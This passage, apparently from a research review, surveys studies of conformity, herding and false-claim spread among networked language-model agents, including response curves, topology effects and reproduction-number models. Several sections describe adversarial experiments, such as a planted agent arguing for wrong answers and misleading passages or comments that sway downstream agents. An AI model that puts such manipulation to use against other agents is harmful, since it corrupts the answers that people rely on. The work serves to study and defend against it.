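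If each agent instead passes on its evidence, the eleventh agent has eleven pieces and follows the majority. It is wrong only when at least six of them are misleading, about 8% of the time, and the error rate would be lower still in a longer line. The two cases have the same links but different message contents.

The rule that agents follow also matters when they pass on only verdicts. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) analyses a version in which agents follow their own evidence when the balance is even. A cascade then starts only when one verdict leads by two, and if each agent's evidence is right 70% of the time, the cascade is wrong 15.5% of the time. The agents could also agree that the first ten will report only what their own evidence suggests. The eleventh could then count the verdicts and do as well as if it had seen the evidence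 itself. Similarly, *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) notes that people who guess repeatedly in groups could reveal their private information by acting on it alone in every round except the last.

| What agents pass on | Rule they follow | Chance that the eleventh agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Weigh everything, toss a coin if balanced | 24.7% |
| Verdicts | Weigh everything, follow own evidence if balanced | 15.7% |
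| Verdicts | First ten ignore one another, eleventh counts | 7.8% |
| Evidence | Go with the majority | 7.8% |

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that these cascades are also fragile. A thousand agents may agree based on two pieces of evidence, so a few new facts that everyone can see may reverse the cascade.

The credit committee does not fit this model well. All four agents read the same application, so none has private facts that could be lost in a cascade, and each passes on its reasons along with its verdict. A later agent can learn from an earlier one only how another role weighed the same facts. If the large models deferred almost every time, the classical mechanism is probably not the main cause.

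### When reasons carry the error

Language models often defer to a message even when they have enough evidence to answer correctly. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest possible network, in which one agent sends a draft answer to another. They identified questions that the receiver could answer correctly from its own evidence, such as retrieved documents or a database's structure. When the receiver also read the sender's message, it got 11.1% of those questions wrong. The rate was as high as 32% among the 25 combinations of receiving model and task. In 77 of the 82 cases they checked, the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer.

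Gong and colleagues relabelled the message as unverified tool output, which made no detectable difference. Blocking all messages would be a poor remedy, because the sender is often right. When the sender was right, removing its message lowered the receiver's accuracy by 21 to 25 points.

In the classical model, a line does better when its members pass on more than a verdict. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, found the opposite in one case. They asked three language models in a chain whether each of 32 officials in Taiwan should lose office in a recall vote. All three agents read the same background material, but the first also read ten social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. The comments moved the first agent's position by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to +1. The shift shrank to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at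 the third, as each moved partway back towards what its own evidence suggested.

Hsu and colleagues then varied what the agents passed on. The later agents drifted from the positions they would have taken alone by an average of 0.097 when they received both a position and reasons, 0.067 when they received only the reasons, and 0.021 when they received only the position. The reasons accounted for most of the influence, even though they contained little new evidence. Only 4.9% of the first agent's explanations repeated a claim from the comments, but their tone had become more negative. A line of agents benefits from independent evidence, but passing on one agent's interpretation can spread its bias. A developer may not be able to tell from the message format which of these the agents are passing on.

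The first agent's susceptibility also varied about fourfold between models, from a shift of 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Hsu and colleagues compared each chain with an identical one without the comments, the order of the models had no detectable effect on how much of the shift survived. Order did have an effect when they compared the agents with their own solo judgements, which suggests that it affects what a chain concludes even when nobody tries to manipulate it. This second result is closer to what Bajaj and colleagues observed.

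### The advantage of speaking first

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured how speaking order affects an agent's influence. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the majority decided. In debates where the two sides began with different answers and the group settled on one of them, the stronger agent's answer won 79.8% of the time when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Across all questions, the group's accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger agent spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. These averages cover ten pairs of models and four sets of questions.

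They then left the stronger agent in last place and changed only its prompt. It won 9.6 points more often when told to be less agreeable, and 11.1 points less often when told to be more agreeable, than with neither instruction. The dif­ference between the two prompts was about 21 points, as much as the agent gained by moving from last place to first. The less agreeable prompt also raised the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. Making the weaker agents more agreeable at the same time helped the stronger agent win more often but reduced the accuracy gain, perhaps because the weaker agents sometimes had useful objections.

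### Herding on songs and stocks

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer sequences. It adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Here, 168,480 agents, running on 13 models, each chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw a running count of earlier recommendations, and a control group did not.

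The counts moved the agents much further from their independent preferences than they had moved people. By a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the agents moved about nine times as far as people when the songs appeared in random order, and four times as far when the most popular appeared first. The comparison is rough because the people listened to music and the agents only read lyrics.

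For each model, Hashemi and colleagues ran eight copies of each version with counts. The copies had the same songs, prompts and flow of information, but different songs led in different copies because early chance recommendations attracted more recommendations. An analyst who knew both the graph and the adoption rule could have predicted that some songs would take a large lead, but not which ones. Among people, the rankings moved back towards independent preferences over time in 15 of 16 groups, while the agents' rankings showed no consistent tendency to do so.

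In a trading experiment, language models herded less than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave four models the same instructions that an earlier study had given 32 finance professionals. Each trader had a private signal about an asset's value and could also see earlier trades. The models disregarded their own signal because of the trading history in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When they did, they traded against the market's direction. The models relied on their private signals so much that it hurt their profits. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximizing profit, the models did follow others when that was profitable, though still not readily.

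In both experiments, agents act in turn and see a record of earlier choices, so the difference in herding must come mainly from something other than the graph. The task may be the cause, but the models and the form of the record also differed. In larger networks of agents that share posts, *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) finds that a cascade's reach depends on the post as well as the network.

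Hashemi and colleagues also found evidence against the claim by Bajaj and colleagues that more capable models are more prone to cascades. Models that scored higher on a general index of capability strayed less from their independent preferences. The correlation was −0.85 when the most popular songs came first and −0.55 when the order was random. Both findings could be correct, because the credit agents read one another's arguments, which a better model may make more persuasive, while the song agents saw only numbers. Hashemi and colleagues warn that communication and harder tasks could make capable models more susceptible. But Bajaj and colleagues based their claim on only three models, all from 2024.

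Even a single model may change how it weighs its own evidence against others' verdicts when the quality of the evidence changes. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a private clue and the verdicts of one to three advisers. When the clues and advisers were right 67% to 70% of the time, the models gave both less than the correct weight under probability theory. When the clues and advisers were right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers' verdicts more than 1.5 times the correct weight and their own clue about 0.8 times. An agent with those weights would copy a single predecessor even when its own evidence disagreed, so a cascade could start with the second agent in line. However, the 55% cases were all legal and the others were medical or investment cases, so the subject may explain some of the change.

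## How many peers it takes to persuade a language model

Most experiments on herding compare a few conditions, such as a message and no message. Forecasting a cascade requires the whole response curve, because an agent that follows three peers out of ten and one that waits for nine behave identically when all ten agree. Several research groups have now measured how a model's answers change with the number or share of peers who hold a view, and some have run the measured agents on networks.

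### A response curve for tomorrow's weather

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, asked a language model whether it accepted claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. The model cannot look up the answer, the claims have no moral content, and changing the temperature makes them more or less plausible. In the prompt, they told the model how many of its ten peers had already accepted the claim and that the others had not given an opinion. The model had to answer with one word, ADOPT or DECLINE.

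Before a language model writes anything, it gives a score to every possible next piece of text. Banerjee and Moghaddas read the scores for the first piece of each answer, here *a* for ADOPT and *d* for DECLINE, and converted them into a probability of adoption:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives about 0.88. This probability was calculated for every number of endorsing peers from 0 to 10. The threshold is the number of endorsing peers at which the probability curve crosses 0.5, which can fall between two whole numbers.

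The probability of adoption followed an S-shaped curve. The first few peers made little difference, the next few raised the probability steeply, and the last ones added little. A strict threshold would produce a vertical step instead. Whether this difference matters depends partly on how the agent picks its words. An agent that always writes the likelier word still has a strict threshold, but one that picks words in proportion to their probabilities sometimes adopts below it. The cumulative chance of early adoption grows each time the agent reconsiders. With a 5% chance at each of 15 independent steps, it has a 54% chance of adopting by the end.

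The prompt may explain some of the S-curve because it included a threshold rule. The standard persona, a "reasonable person" named Morgan, came with an instruction to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did, unless it was clearly false. But S-curves also appear without such a persona. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, gave models a yes-or-no question, a previous answer and the share of peers who disagreed with it. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically switched once more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched at 40% to 50%.

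Banerjee and Moghaddas used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and repeated the work with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both are far smaller than today's leading models, and their one-word answers left no room for reasoning or checking.

### What moves the threshold

Less plausible claims needed endorsement from more peers to persuade a model, but enough peers could persuade it of even an implausible claim. The thresholds below are numbers of endorsing peers out of ten.

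| Model and claim | Plausible | Borderline | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, temperature of 22, 35 or 45 °C | 2.1 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3B, commute of 35 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours | 3.3 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

The source mattered as much as the claim. To accept a plausible temperature, the Qwen model needed three peers when the prompt described them as professional meteorologists, and 9.4 when it described them as people known for spreading rumours. Persona had the widest effect. A model with a credulous persona accepted both plausible and implausible claims from a single peer, but one with a sceptical persona never accepted either, even when all ten peers did.

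Background information shifted the thresholds too. A forecast of 22 °C met much more resistance after the prompt mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that all these changes work through one quantity, how well the new claim fits what the model already believes. A sum of separate effects for claim, source and persona accounted for 92% of the variation in the Qwen model's thresholds and 80% in Mistral's. If adding effects works as well elsewhere, a developer could estimate many thresholds from a few measurements. Their other main finding is that a single dimension captures 98% of the variation, but they first subtracted each claim's average threshold. This removes the main effect of plausibility, so the figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It mostly shows that source and persona have a similar pattern of effects at each level of plausibility.

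Even a meaningless label can change how readily a model follows others. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the answers of seven peers who all chose the same wrong option. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue", without explaining what the group was, it followed a blue majority 16.4% of the time and a green majority 4.2% of the time. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the no-label rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group membership.

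However, the source does not always matter. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested several levels of authority and found that eight models complied with a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, with no consistent difference between a casual remark by a few people and an executive order. Perhaps a reliable source matters more when a model is judging whether something is true than when it is deciding how to behave.

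The stakes of disagreeing can also change how much a model conforms, even when the number of peers stays fixed. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had models vote on whether a room should display a banana or an apple, after hearing that colleagues preferred the other fruit. They varied one sentence in the prompt to make the ballot named or secret, and another to make the vote count or not count towards a performance review. Four of six models conformed more when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly changed its behavior when the ballot was named, but conformed much more when its vote would affect its review.

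### Larger and newer models

Tests on larger models give less support for a single S-curve. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on questions that each model could answer correctly alone. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the models switched to a wrong answer 11.2% of the time when one peer gave it and 22.8% of the time when four peers all gave it. On short factual questions without answer options, the rates were 42.5% and 71.0%.

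These averages rise more slowly than simple contagion predicts. If each peer had an independent chance of persuading the model, four peers would succeed about 38% of the time on the exam and 89% on the factual questions. The averages could still hide reinforcement. If one peer is enough to change some answers, others need three and the rest never change, the average rises slowly even though many individual answers have a sharp threshold. The effect also varied by model, with four wrong peers reversing 1.8% of one model's correct exam answers and 83.7% of another's. More accurate models tended to conform less, but model size made no difference.

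The models followed their peers less often when the peers expressed certainty, and slightly more often when the peers gave a one-line reason. Earlier studies summarized in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that confident peers were more persuasive, so the effect of certainty may depend on how the prompt conveys it.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of averaging by asking each question 100 times under each condition. They tested six recent models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, on sentences with a missing word. The prompt listed other participants who all chose a word that the model had chosen less often than its favourite when answering alone. If the model had produced that word unprompted in an earlier stage, one participant raised the word's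 share of the answers by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. Five participants had almost as much effect as ten. If the word's meaning was very different from that of the model's favourite, even ten participants had almost no effect.

The curve can vary greatly between questions, even within one model. In a sentence about the view from a mountain top, GPT-6 Sol always chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular" when asked alone. It chose "spectacular" 9% of the time after seeing one participant do so and 99% after seeing two, which is close to a strict two-contact rule. But it never switched to "astonishing" in the same sentence, even after seeing ten participants choose it. In a sentence about a new pupil, the model chose "isolation" over "loneliness" 41% of the time when asked alone and 81% after seeing one participant choose it, which is closer to a simple contagion.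 Using any one of these curves to predict the others would produce badly wrong forecasts.

### Thirty agents on two kinds of network

Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 copies of their agent on networks. At each step, every undecided agent received a prompt about its contacts and adopted the claim with the probability the model gave. They compared a ring in which each agent has three contacts on each side with a randomly rewired network of the same average degree. Clustering was 0.60 in the ring and 0.20 in the random network, which is about as low as expected for a random network of that size and density. About 12% of the agents, three or four, started with the claim that it would be 36 °C.

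Across 100 runs on each network, the claim reached an average of 67% of the agents (about 20) on the clustered network and 43% (about 13) on the random one. The result held with the other model and with the claims about commuting.

| Model and claim | Mean final share, clustered | Mean final share, random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, temperature | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, temperature | 0.83 | 0.65 |
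| Qwen 3B, commute | 0.62 | 0.48 |

This is good evidence that topology can affect how a belief spreads among language model agents, in the same direction that Centola found among people. But the results of the runs overlapped a great deal. In the first comparison, a randomly chosen run from the clustered network would beat one from the random network about 68% of the time, counting ties as half a win. In the other two comparisons, the figure is about 60%.

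The choice of 36 °C also matters, because it put the comparison in what Banerjee and Moghaddas call the marginal regime, the narrow range of plausibility in which a claim may or may not spread widely. They had found this range by varying the temperature in separate simulations on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many more contacts than the rest. Claims well above this range of plausibility took over the population, and claims well below it did not. Topology can therefore make a difference of 24 percentage points between two networks when a claim is finely balanced, but the gap would probably be much smaller for a forecast of 22 °C or 60 °C.

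Within the marginal range, the scale-free networks also produced two-peaked outcomes. Under the same settings, some runs ended with most agents believing the claim, others ended with few, and little fell in between, so an average final share would describe hardly any of them. There were only 20 runs at each temperature, and each used a new network and new starters generated by the same procedure, so differences in who was connected to whom may explain part of the split. Even so, an operator who knew the procedure, the claim and the response curve could have estimated only the probability of each outcome.

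The simulations also convert every neighbourhood into a count out of ten, which assumes that agents respond to the share of their contacts who believe the claim. An agent with one believer among six contacts gets roughly the same prompt as an agent with five among thirty. The response curve can't test this assumption because it covers only groups of ten peers. If real agents respond to the number of believers instead, the simulations would understate how much extra links help the claim spread.

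### How a prompt moves a network between regimes

A measured threshold determines how many believing contacts an agent needs before it adopts a claim. Suppose three neighbouring agents on the ring of 30 hold a plausible claim, and each other agent adopts it once the share of believers among its six contacts reaches its threshold. When peers are described as experts, the threshold is three out of ten, so two believing contacts are enough. The claim advances two places in each direction per step and reaches all 30 agents in seven steps. When peers are described as unreliable, the threshold is 9.4 out of ten, so all six contacts must believe the claim. The agents next to the starters each have only three believing contacts, so the claim never spreads. Both cases use the same graph, model and claim, and differ only in a few words describing the peers.

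Changing the agents' persona can even reverse which network is safer. Credulous agents adopt a claim after hearing it from one peer, so it spreads as a simple contagion and long ties speed it up. Sceptical agents never adopt it, so no arrangement of links produces a cascade. Between these extremes, when one contact is rarely enough and several usually are, clustering can help the claim spread, as Banerjee and Moghaddas found and as the simulations by Wan and colleagues would predict. A developer who edits a system prompt to make agents more cooperative may therefore make the safer of two designs the riskier one without changing any links.

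Making every agent sceptical would help them resist wrong peers, but they would also reject more valid corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompting methods that asked for an immediate answer, and every one that significantly helped models keep correct answers also made them less likely to accept corrections. On the exam, the strongest published method raised resistance to wrong peers by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity to correct ones by 15.3 points. Only asking the model to work through the question first improved both, and only on exam subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer themselves.

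Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed that network structure can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on which answer the majority holds. They placed 100 Gemini agents on each of ten networks and asked whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. At the start, 80% of the agents held one answer and 20% the other. When the majority answered no, every agent adopted that answer in every run on every network, usually within four or five rounds. When the majority answered yes, the result depended on the network. All ten runs reached consensus on a lattice, where agents have only nearby contacts, but none did on the fully connected network or the most clustered one.

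The measured thresholds explain most of this. On this question, an agent that had answered yes switched when about 55% of its peers disagreed, but an agent that had answered no held out until about 95% did. Agents in a 20% minority typically face about 80% disagreement, far above the first threshold but below the second. In the fully connected network, every agent in a "no" minority faces 81% disagreement, which is too little to make any of them switch. On the lattice, chance probably places a few of them among neighbours who almost all say yes. Once those few switch, the agents beside them face more disagreement and can switch too. Topology therefore appears decisive when the majority says yes and irrelevant when it says no, so testing only one case would mislead an operator.

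### Replacing people with agents

All the agents in these networks run the same model, but in many real networks agents will act alongside people, whose thresholds may be quite different. Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, studied such mixtures by giving language models choice experiments that people had already completed. The 2026 version covers two settings, with 277 people in one and 284 in the other, and five models: GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Claude Haiku 4.5.

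A choice experiment measures a threshold indirectly. Participants choose repeatedly among options that differ in several features, including how many of their peers have adopted each one, and researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature adds to an option's appeal. In the simplest calculation, an option with no adopters falls short of what a participant would accept by an amount *g*, adoption by all the participant's peers would add *w* to its appeal, and each peer adds an equal amount. The threshold, or the share of peers who must adopt before the participant does, is then *g/w*. If *g* is 3 and *w* is 10, the participant adopts once 30% of peers have. If *g* is zero, the threshold is zero and the participant adopts even if no peers have. If *g* is greater than *w*, the participant doesn't adopt even when all peers have.

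The language models tended to have lower thresholds than people. They also tended to give the social signal more weight, except for GPT-5 mini. The signal accounted for 11.8% of the importance of all the features in GPT-5 mini's choices, compared with 13.0% for people, yet the model's average threshold was still lower. This is possible because the threshold also depends on the shortfall. An agent with a social weight of 9 but a shortfall of only 1 adopts when 11% of its peers have, even though it gives peers slightly less weight than the person with a weight of 10. A developer who measured only how strongly a model responds to social pressure could miss how little pressure it needs to adopt.

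Hitz and colleagues used the thresholds in 155,520 simulations on 18 real school friendship networks, with four ways of choosing the first adopters. Replacing 20% of the people with GPT-3.5 agents multiplied the number of adopters by 1.14 in one setting and by 2.22 in the other. The networks were the same in both settings, so the difference came from what was spreading and how people and agents responded to it.

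Suppose 100 people all see one another. Ten adopt at the start, and each of the rest will adopt once 25% of the others have. No one else adopts. If 20 of the people, including two of the starters, are replaced with agents that need only 10%, the 18 agents that aren't starters adopt at once. That brings the total to 28, and everyone else follows. If the people needed 30% instead, adoption would stop at 28, and if they needed only 10%, everyone would have adopted even without the agents. The effect of adding easily persuaded agents therefore depends on whether they raise adoption to a threshold the people wouldn't have reached without them, much as one person's threshold decided the outcome in Granovetter's crowd.

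The simulations show that topology alone cannot predict how far a behaviour spreads, since reach more than doubled in one setting although the links did not change. The exact factors are a poor guide to current systems because GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The simulations also kept the networks fixed and had each adopter respond only to the share of its contacts who had adopted, regardless of who those contacts were. Real agents may distinguish between people and other agents. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, models followed a wrong majority 17.4% of the time when its members were AI assistants and 11.8% when they were human. If the same bias holds in a mixed network, 20 agents that mostly talk to one another could set off a cascade that would not occur if the same agents were scattered among people.

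## False reports and the message budget

A response curve describes what an agent does with the messages it receives. The number it receives may depend on how other agents divide their communication among their contacts. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that this division can determine whether extra links make a false claim more likely to spread widely.

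### Four states and a reproduction number

Their model follows one false claim through a network where each agent is always in one of four states. A susceptible agent has not received the claim. An exposed agent has received it but has not repeated it. An infectious agent states the claim as true, uses it or passes it on. A corrected agent has rejected the claim and still has the evidence against it. Researchers can assign these states from the agents' messages without inferring beliefs.

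An exposed agent either adopts the claim or rejects it, and an infectious agent eventually corrects itself. A susceptible agent can check the claim before another agent mentions it and become corrected straight away. A corrected agent becomes susceptible again if it loses its evidence, perhaps because the evidence dropped out of its context window.

In this model, the reproduction number is

R = q × τ × λ.

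Here q is susceptibility, the chance that a single exposure to the claim makes an agent adopt it. It is lower when agents check claims in advance or reject them on arrival. The exposure per link, τ, is the average number of times an adopter exposes a given contact to the claim before correcting itself. Only λ, the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, depends on the graph.

λ can be found by giving every agent the number 1 and repeatedly replacing each agent's number with the sum of its contacts' numbers. Over many rounds, the numbers grow by an average factor of λ per round. If every agent has degree k, all the numbers become k, then k², and so on, so λ equals k, which is 4 on the ring of 20 agents. In a star with one supervisor and nine workers, λ is 3, although the average degree is only 1.8, because whatever reaches the supervisor can go back out to all nine workers.

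This is a simple contagion, since an exposed agent is equally likely to adopt the claim whether one colleague or five have repeated it. The formula slightly overstates growth because it counts all k of an adopter's contacts, including the one that passed on the claim.

### Fixed exposure per link or per sender

In a group chat, every reader gets the whole message, so adding a reader doesn't reduce what the others receive. Each link therefore carries a fixed exposure τ. On a regular graph, where all agents have the same degree k, R = qτk, so doubling the number of links doubles R.

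Now suppose that an adopter can produce only b exposures in total before it corrects itself, and splits them evenly among its contacts. Each link carries b/k, so

R = q × (b/k) × k = qb,

and the degree cancels out. The result does not require a regular graph. An adopter delivers b exposures however many colleagues share them, and each exposure produces a new adopter with probability q. Niu and colleagues prove that R equals qb on every graph in which all agents are equally susceptible and each has somebody to send to.

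The values below use q = 1/3, τ = 0.12 and b = 1.8.

| Degree | R with fixed exposure per link | R with a fixed budget per sender |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

Shared files and group chats are closer to the case of fixed exposure per link, while an agent that writes to its colleagues one at a time, in a limited number of turns, is closer to having a fixed budget. A limit on reading works like a limit on sending. If each agent divides a fixed amount of attention among everything it reads, R is again the same on every graph in which each agent hears from at least one other agent.

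Real systems may fall in between. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (*From Spark to Fire*, 2026) derived a similar growth test and fitted their model to runs in which agents could pass on a meaningless codeword. The estimated chance of transmission per link in each round was 0.92 in a layered network, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another. An analyst who applied the layered network's rate to the mesh would therefore overestimate how fast the codeword spreads there. Agents can repeat a codeword without believing it, though, so the rates for a false claim could be quite different.

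### What the threshold leaves open

Two networks with the same R can have cascades of very different sizes. Suppose 32 agents with a fixed sender budget work in 16 separate pairs. R is qb, the same as if all 32 talked to one another, but a claim that starts in one pair can never reach more than two agents. In this case, topology has a large effect on the final size of a cascade without changing the early-growth threshold.

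The chance of an outbreak can vary as well. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents on regular graphs of seven different degrees, from 8 to 30, with three levels of susceptibility and both kinds of budget. They ran each of the 42 combinations 500 times and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the claim.

With fixed exposure per link and q = 1/3, raising the degree from 16 to 30 increased the share of runs with an outbreak from 4.6% to 19.6%. With q = 2/3, the share rose from 26.6% to 58.4%. The change was gradual, with some outbreaks when R was well below 1 and many runs without an outbreak when R was well above 1.

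With a fixed sender budget and q = 2/3, R was 1.2 at every degree, yet the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%. With 500 runs per combination, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The threshold is only an average over the early stage of spread, which is short in a group of 32.

In a strict one-way chain, λ is zero because messages never return to an agent that has already spoken. Growth therefore cannot sustain itself, but a claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) tested a related measure on a task in which agents updated a record over 12 steps and made their own mistakes. By this measure, the chain was the most stable of three designs, but its total error averaged 2,094, compared with 1,241 in a mesh and 1,184 in a star. The chain used one agent per step, while the other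 designs combined the work of four, which probably cancelled out some of the mistakes in a way that an eigenvalue doesn't measure.

### Reliability against spread

Niu and colleagues add a reason for agents to communicate, because if links only spread errors, the safest network would have no links. Each agent forms its own opinion, which is right with probability p, and takes a majority vote among that opinion and those of its contacts. More contacts make the majority more reliable, as long as the opinions are independent.

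In one example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and must reach 90% reliability by majority vote. That takes 17 opinions, so each agent needs its own opinion and those of at least 16 contacts. An even number of opinions is no better than the odd number just below it, because the extra opinion can create a tie but can't reverse the majority.

Suppose each link carries a fixed exposure of 0.12. The lowest R that any sufficiently reliable network can have is then q × 0.12 × 16, or 1.92q, which a regular graph of degree 16 achieves. The largest eigenvalue is never below the average degree, so giving some agents more than 16 contacts raises the risk without helping the agents that have only 16. A safe and reliable network therefore exists only if q is below about 0.52.

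| Susceptibility q | R at degree 16 | R when all 32 agents are linked | Degrees that are reliable and keep R below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | None |

The same graph of degree 16 can be comfortably safe or unsafe depending on how readily agents accept a false claim. The middle row has an intermediate range of connectivity. Methods that learn sparse graphs from data look for this range by experiment. In the bottom row, no rearrangement of the links will help, so the operator must make the agents harder to mislead, reduce the exposure per link or accept lower reliability.

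The reliability estimate in this calculation is optimistic. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were identical, a majority of any size would be right only 65% of the time. The calculation also assumes that agents vote before they influence one another, but the experiments on herding found that agents adopt one another's answers. Both problems would increase the number of contacts needed for 90% reliability, or make it unattainable. A fixed sender budget would require another change to the calculation, because a sender that sends each contact fewer errors presumably also sends fewer correct answers.

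### Six agents that followed a rule

Niu and colleagues also tested the effect of extra links on a real model, grok-4.3. They placed six copies of it in a cycle (degree 2), a denser ring (degree 4) and an all-to-all network (degree 5). Each of the 36 tasks was a fictional question with two possible answers. One agent started with the wrong answer, and each of its contacts received that answer alongside a correct report from a private source. In 12 of the tasks, they let the claim spread until it stopped.

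| Degree | Average number of immediate adopters | Share of exposed contacts that adopted | Final share of the other five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 | 33% |

The number of immediate adopters rose in exact proportion to degree, as fixed exposure per link predicts. But the prompt displayed a reliability for every source: 0.80 for the false report and 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90 for the six agents' private sources. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the claim with the higher reliability, or answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. The agents with private sources at 0.74 and 0.78 would therefore always accept the false report when exposed to it. Because the experiment rotated the reliabilities evenly around the network, these two made up exactly a third of the exposed contacts. The average numbers of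 immediate adopters, 2/3, 4/3 and 5/3, could therefore have been calculated before the experiment by assuming that the model would choose the higher reliability.

The experiment thus confirms that grok-4.3 can compare two numbers and that the software delivered the messages correctly. It does not estimate q for natural errors, which come without a label stating their reliability. Niu and colleagues call the experiment a controlled instruction-following test.

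The final column is more informative about topology. In the cycle, agents that rejected the claim sometimes blocked its route to an agent that would have accepted it. At degree 4, the claim reached every agent that would accept it, so adding the remaining links increased the number of immediate adopters but not the final total.

Adoption is much less uniform when no rule dictates it. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three debating agents a misleading passage without telling it that the passage might be false. Across three models and three kinds of question, this agent stated the intended wrong answer in its first turn in 30% to 64% of debates. The other two agents switched to its answer 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate, a threefold difference even though the network stayed the same. When it disagreed with them, they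 were no more likely to adopt its answer than that of a dissenting agent that had not read the passage. The misinformed agent caused more switches mainly because it disagreed more often.

### One liar among six agents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a better-known set of experiments, *NetSafe*, and concluded that more connected networks are more vulnerable. They instructed one of six agents to argue for a wrong answer over ten rounds and measured the accuracy of the other five. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, which is several generations old.

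The table shows how many percentage points of final accuracy each network lost compared with a network without an attacker. The network measures that Yu and colleagues report for the "star" match a hub whose five outer agents also form a ring.

| Network | Links | λ | Loss on facts | Loss on commonsense | Loss on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1.80 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Binary tree | 5 | 1.90 | 17.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
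| Cycle | 6 | 2.00 | 13.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Star with outer ring | 10 | 3.45 | 26.1 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| All-to-all | 15 | 5.00 | 13.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The all-to-all network lost half as much as the star on facts and less than any other network on maths, though it should have done worst if exposure per link were fixed. One explanation is that agents respond to the share of their colleagues who hold a view. The attacker at the star's hub supplied one of the three opinions that each outer agent read, compared with one of five in the all-to-all network.

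The results with two attackers fit this explanation. The attackers supplied two of the five opinions in the all-to-all network, and its loss on facts rose from 13.1 points to 35.0. The chain's loss rose only from 9.5 to 12.3. The all-to-all network went from second safest to nearly the worst, a change that an operator would not have expected after testing it against a single attacker.

Yu and colleagues report that standard graph measures predicted their results poorly, but one measure, eigenvector centrality, did better than they suggest. It rates an agent highly if its contacts are themselves well connected. The more central the attacker was by this measure, the lower the final accuracy on facts and commonsense, with a rank correlation of −0.90 for both. They averaged these correlations with the 0.10 for maths and treated the negative result as a failure, although a central attacker should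 lower accuracy. However, the correlations are based on only five networks, and moving the attacker from the hub of the star to its edge improved commonsense accuracy by only about two points. Some other difference between the graphs may explain the correlations.

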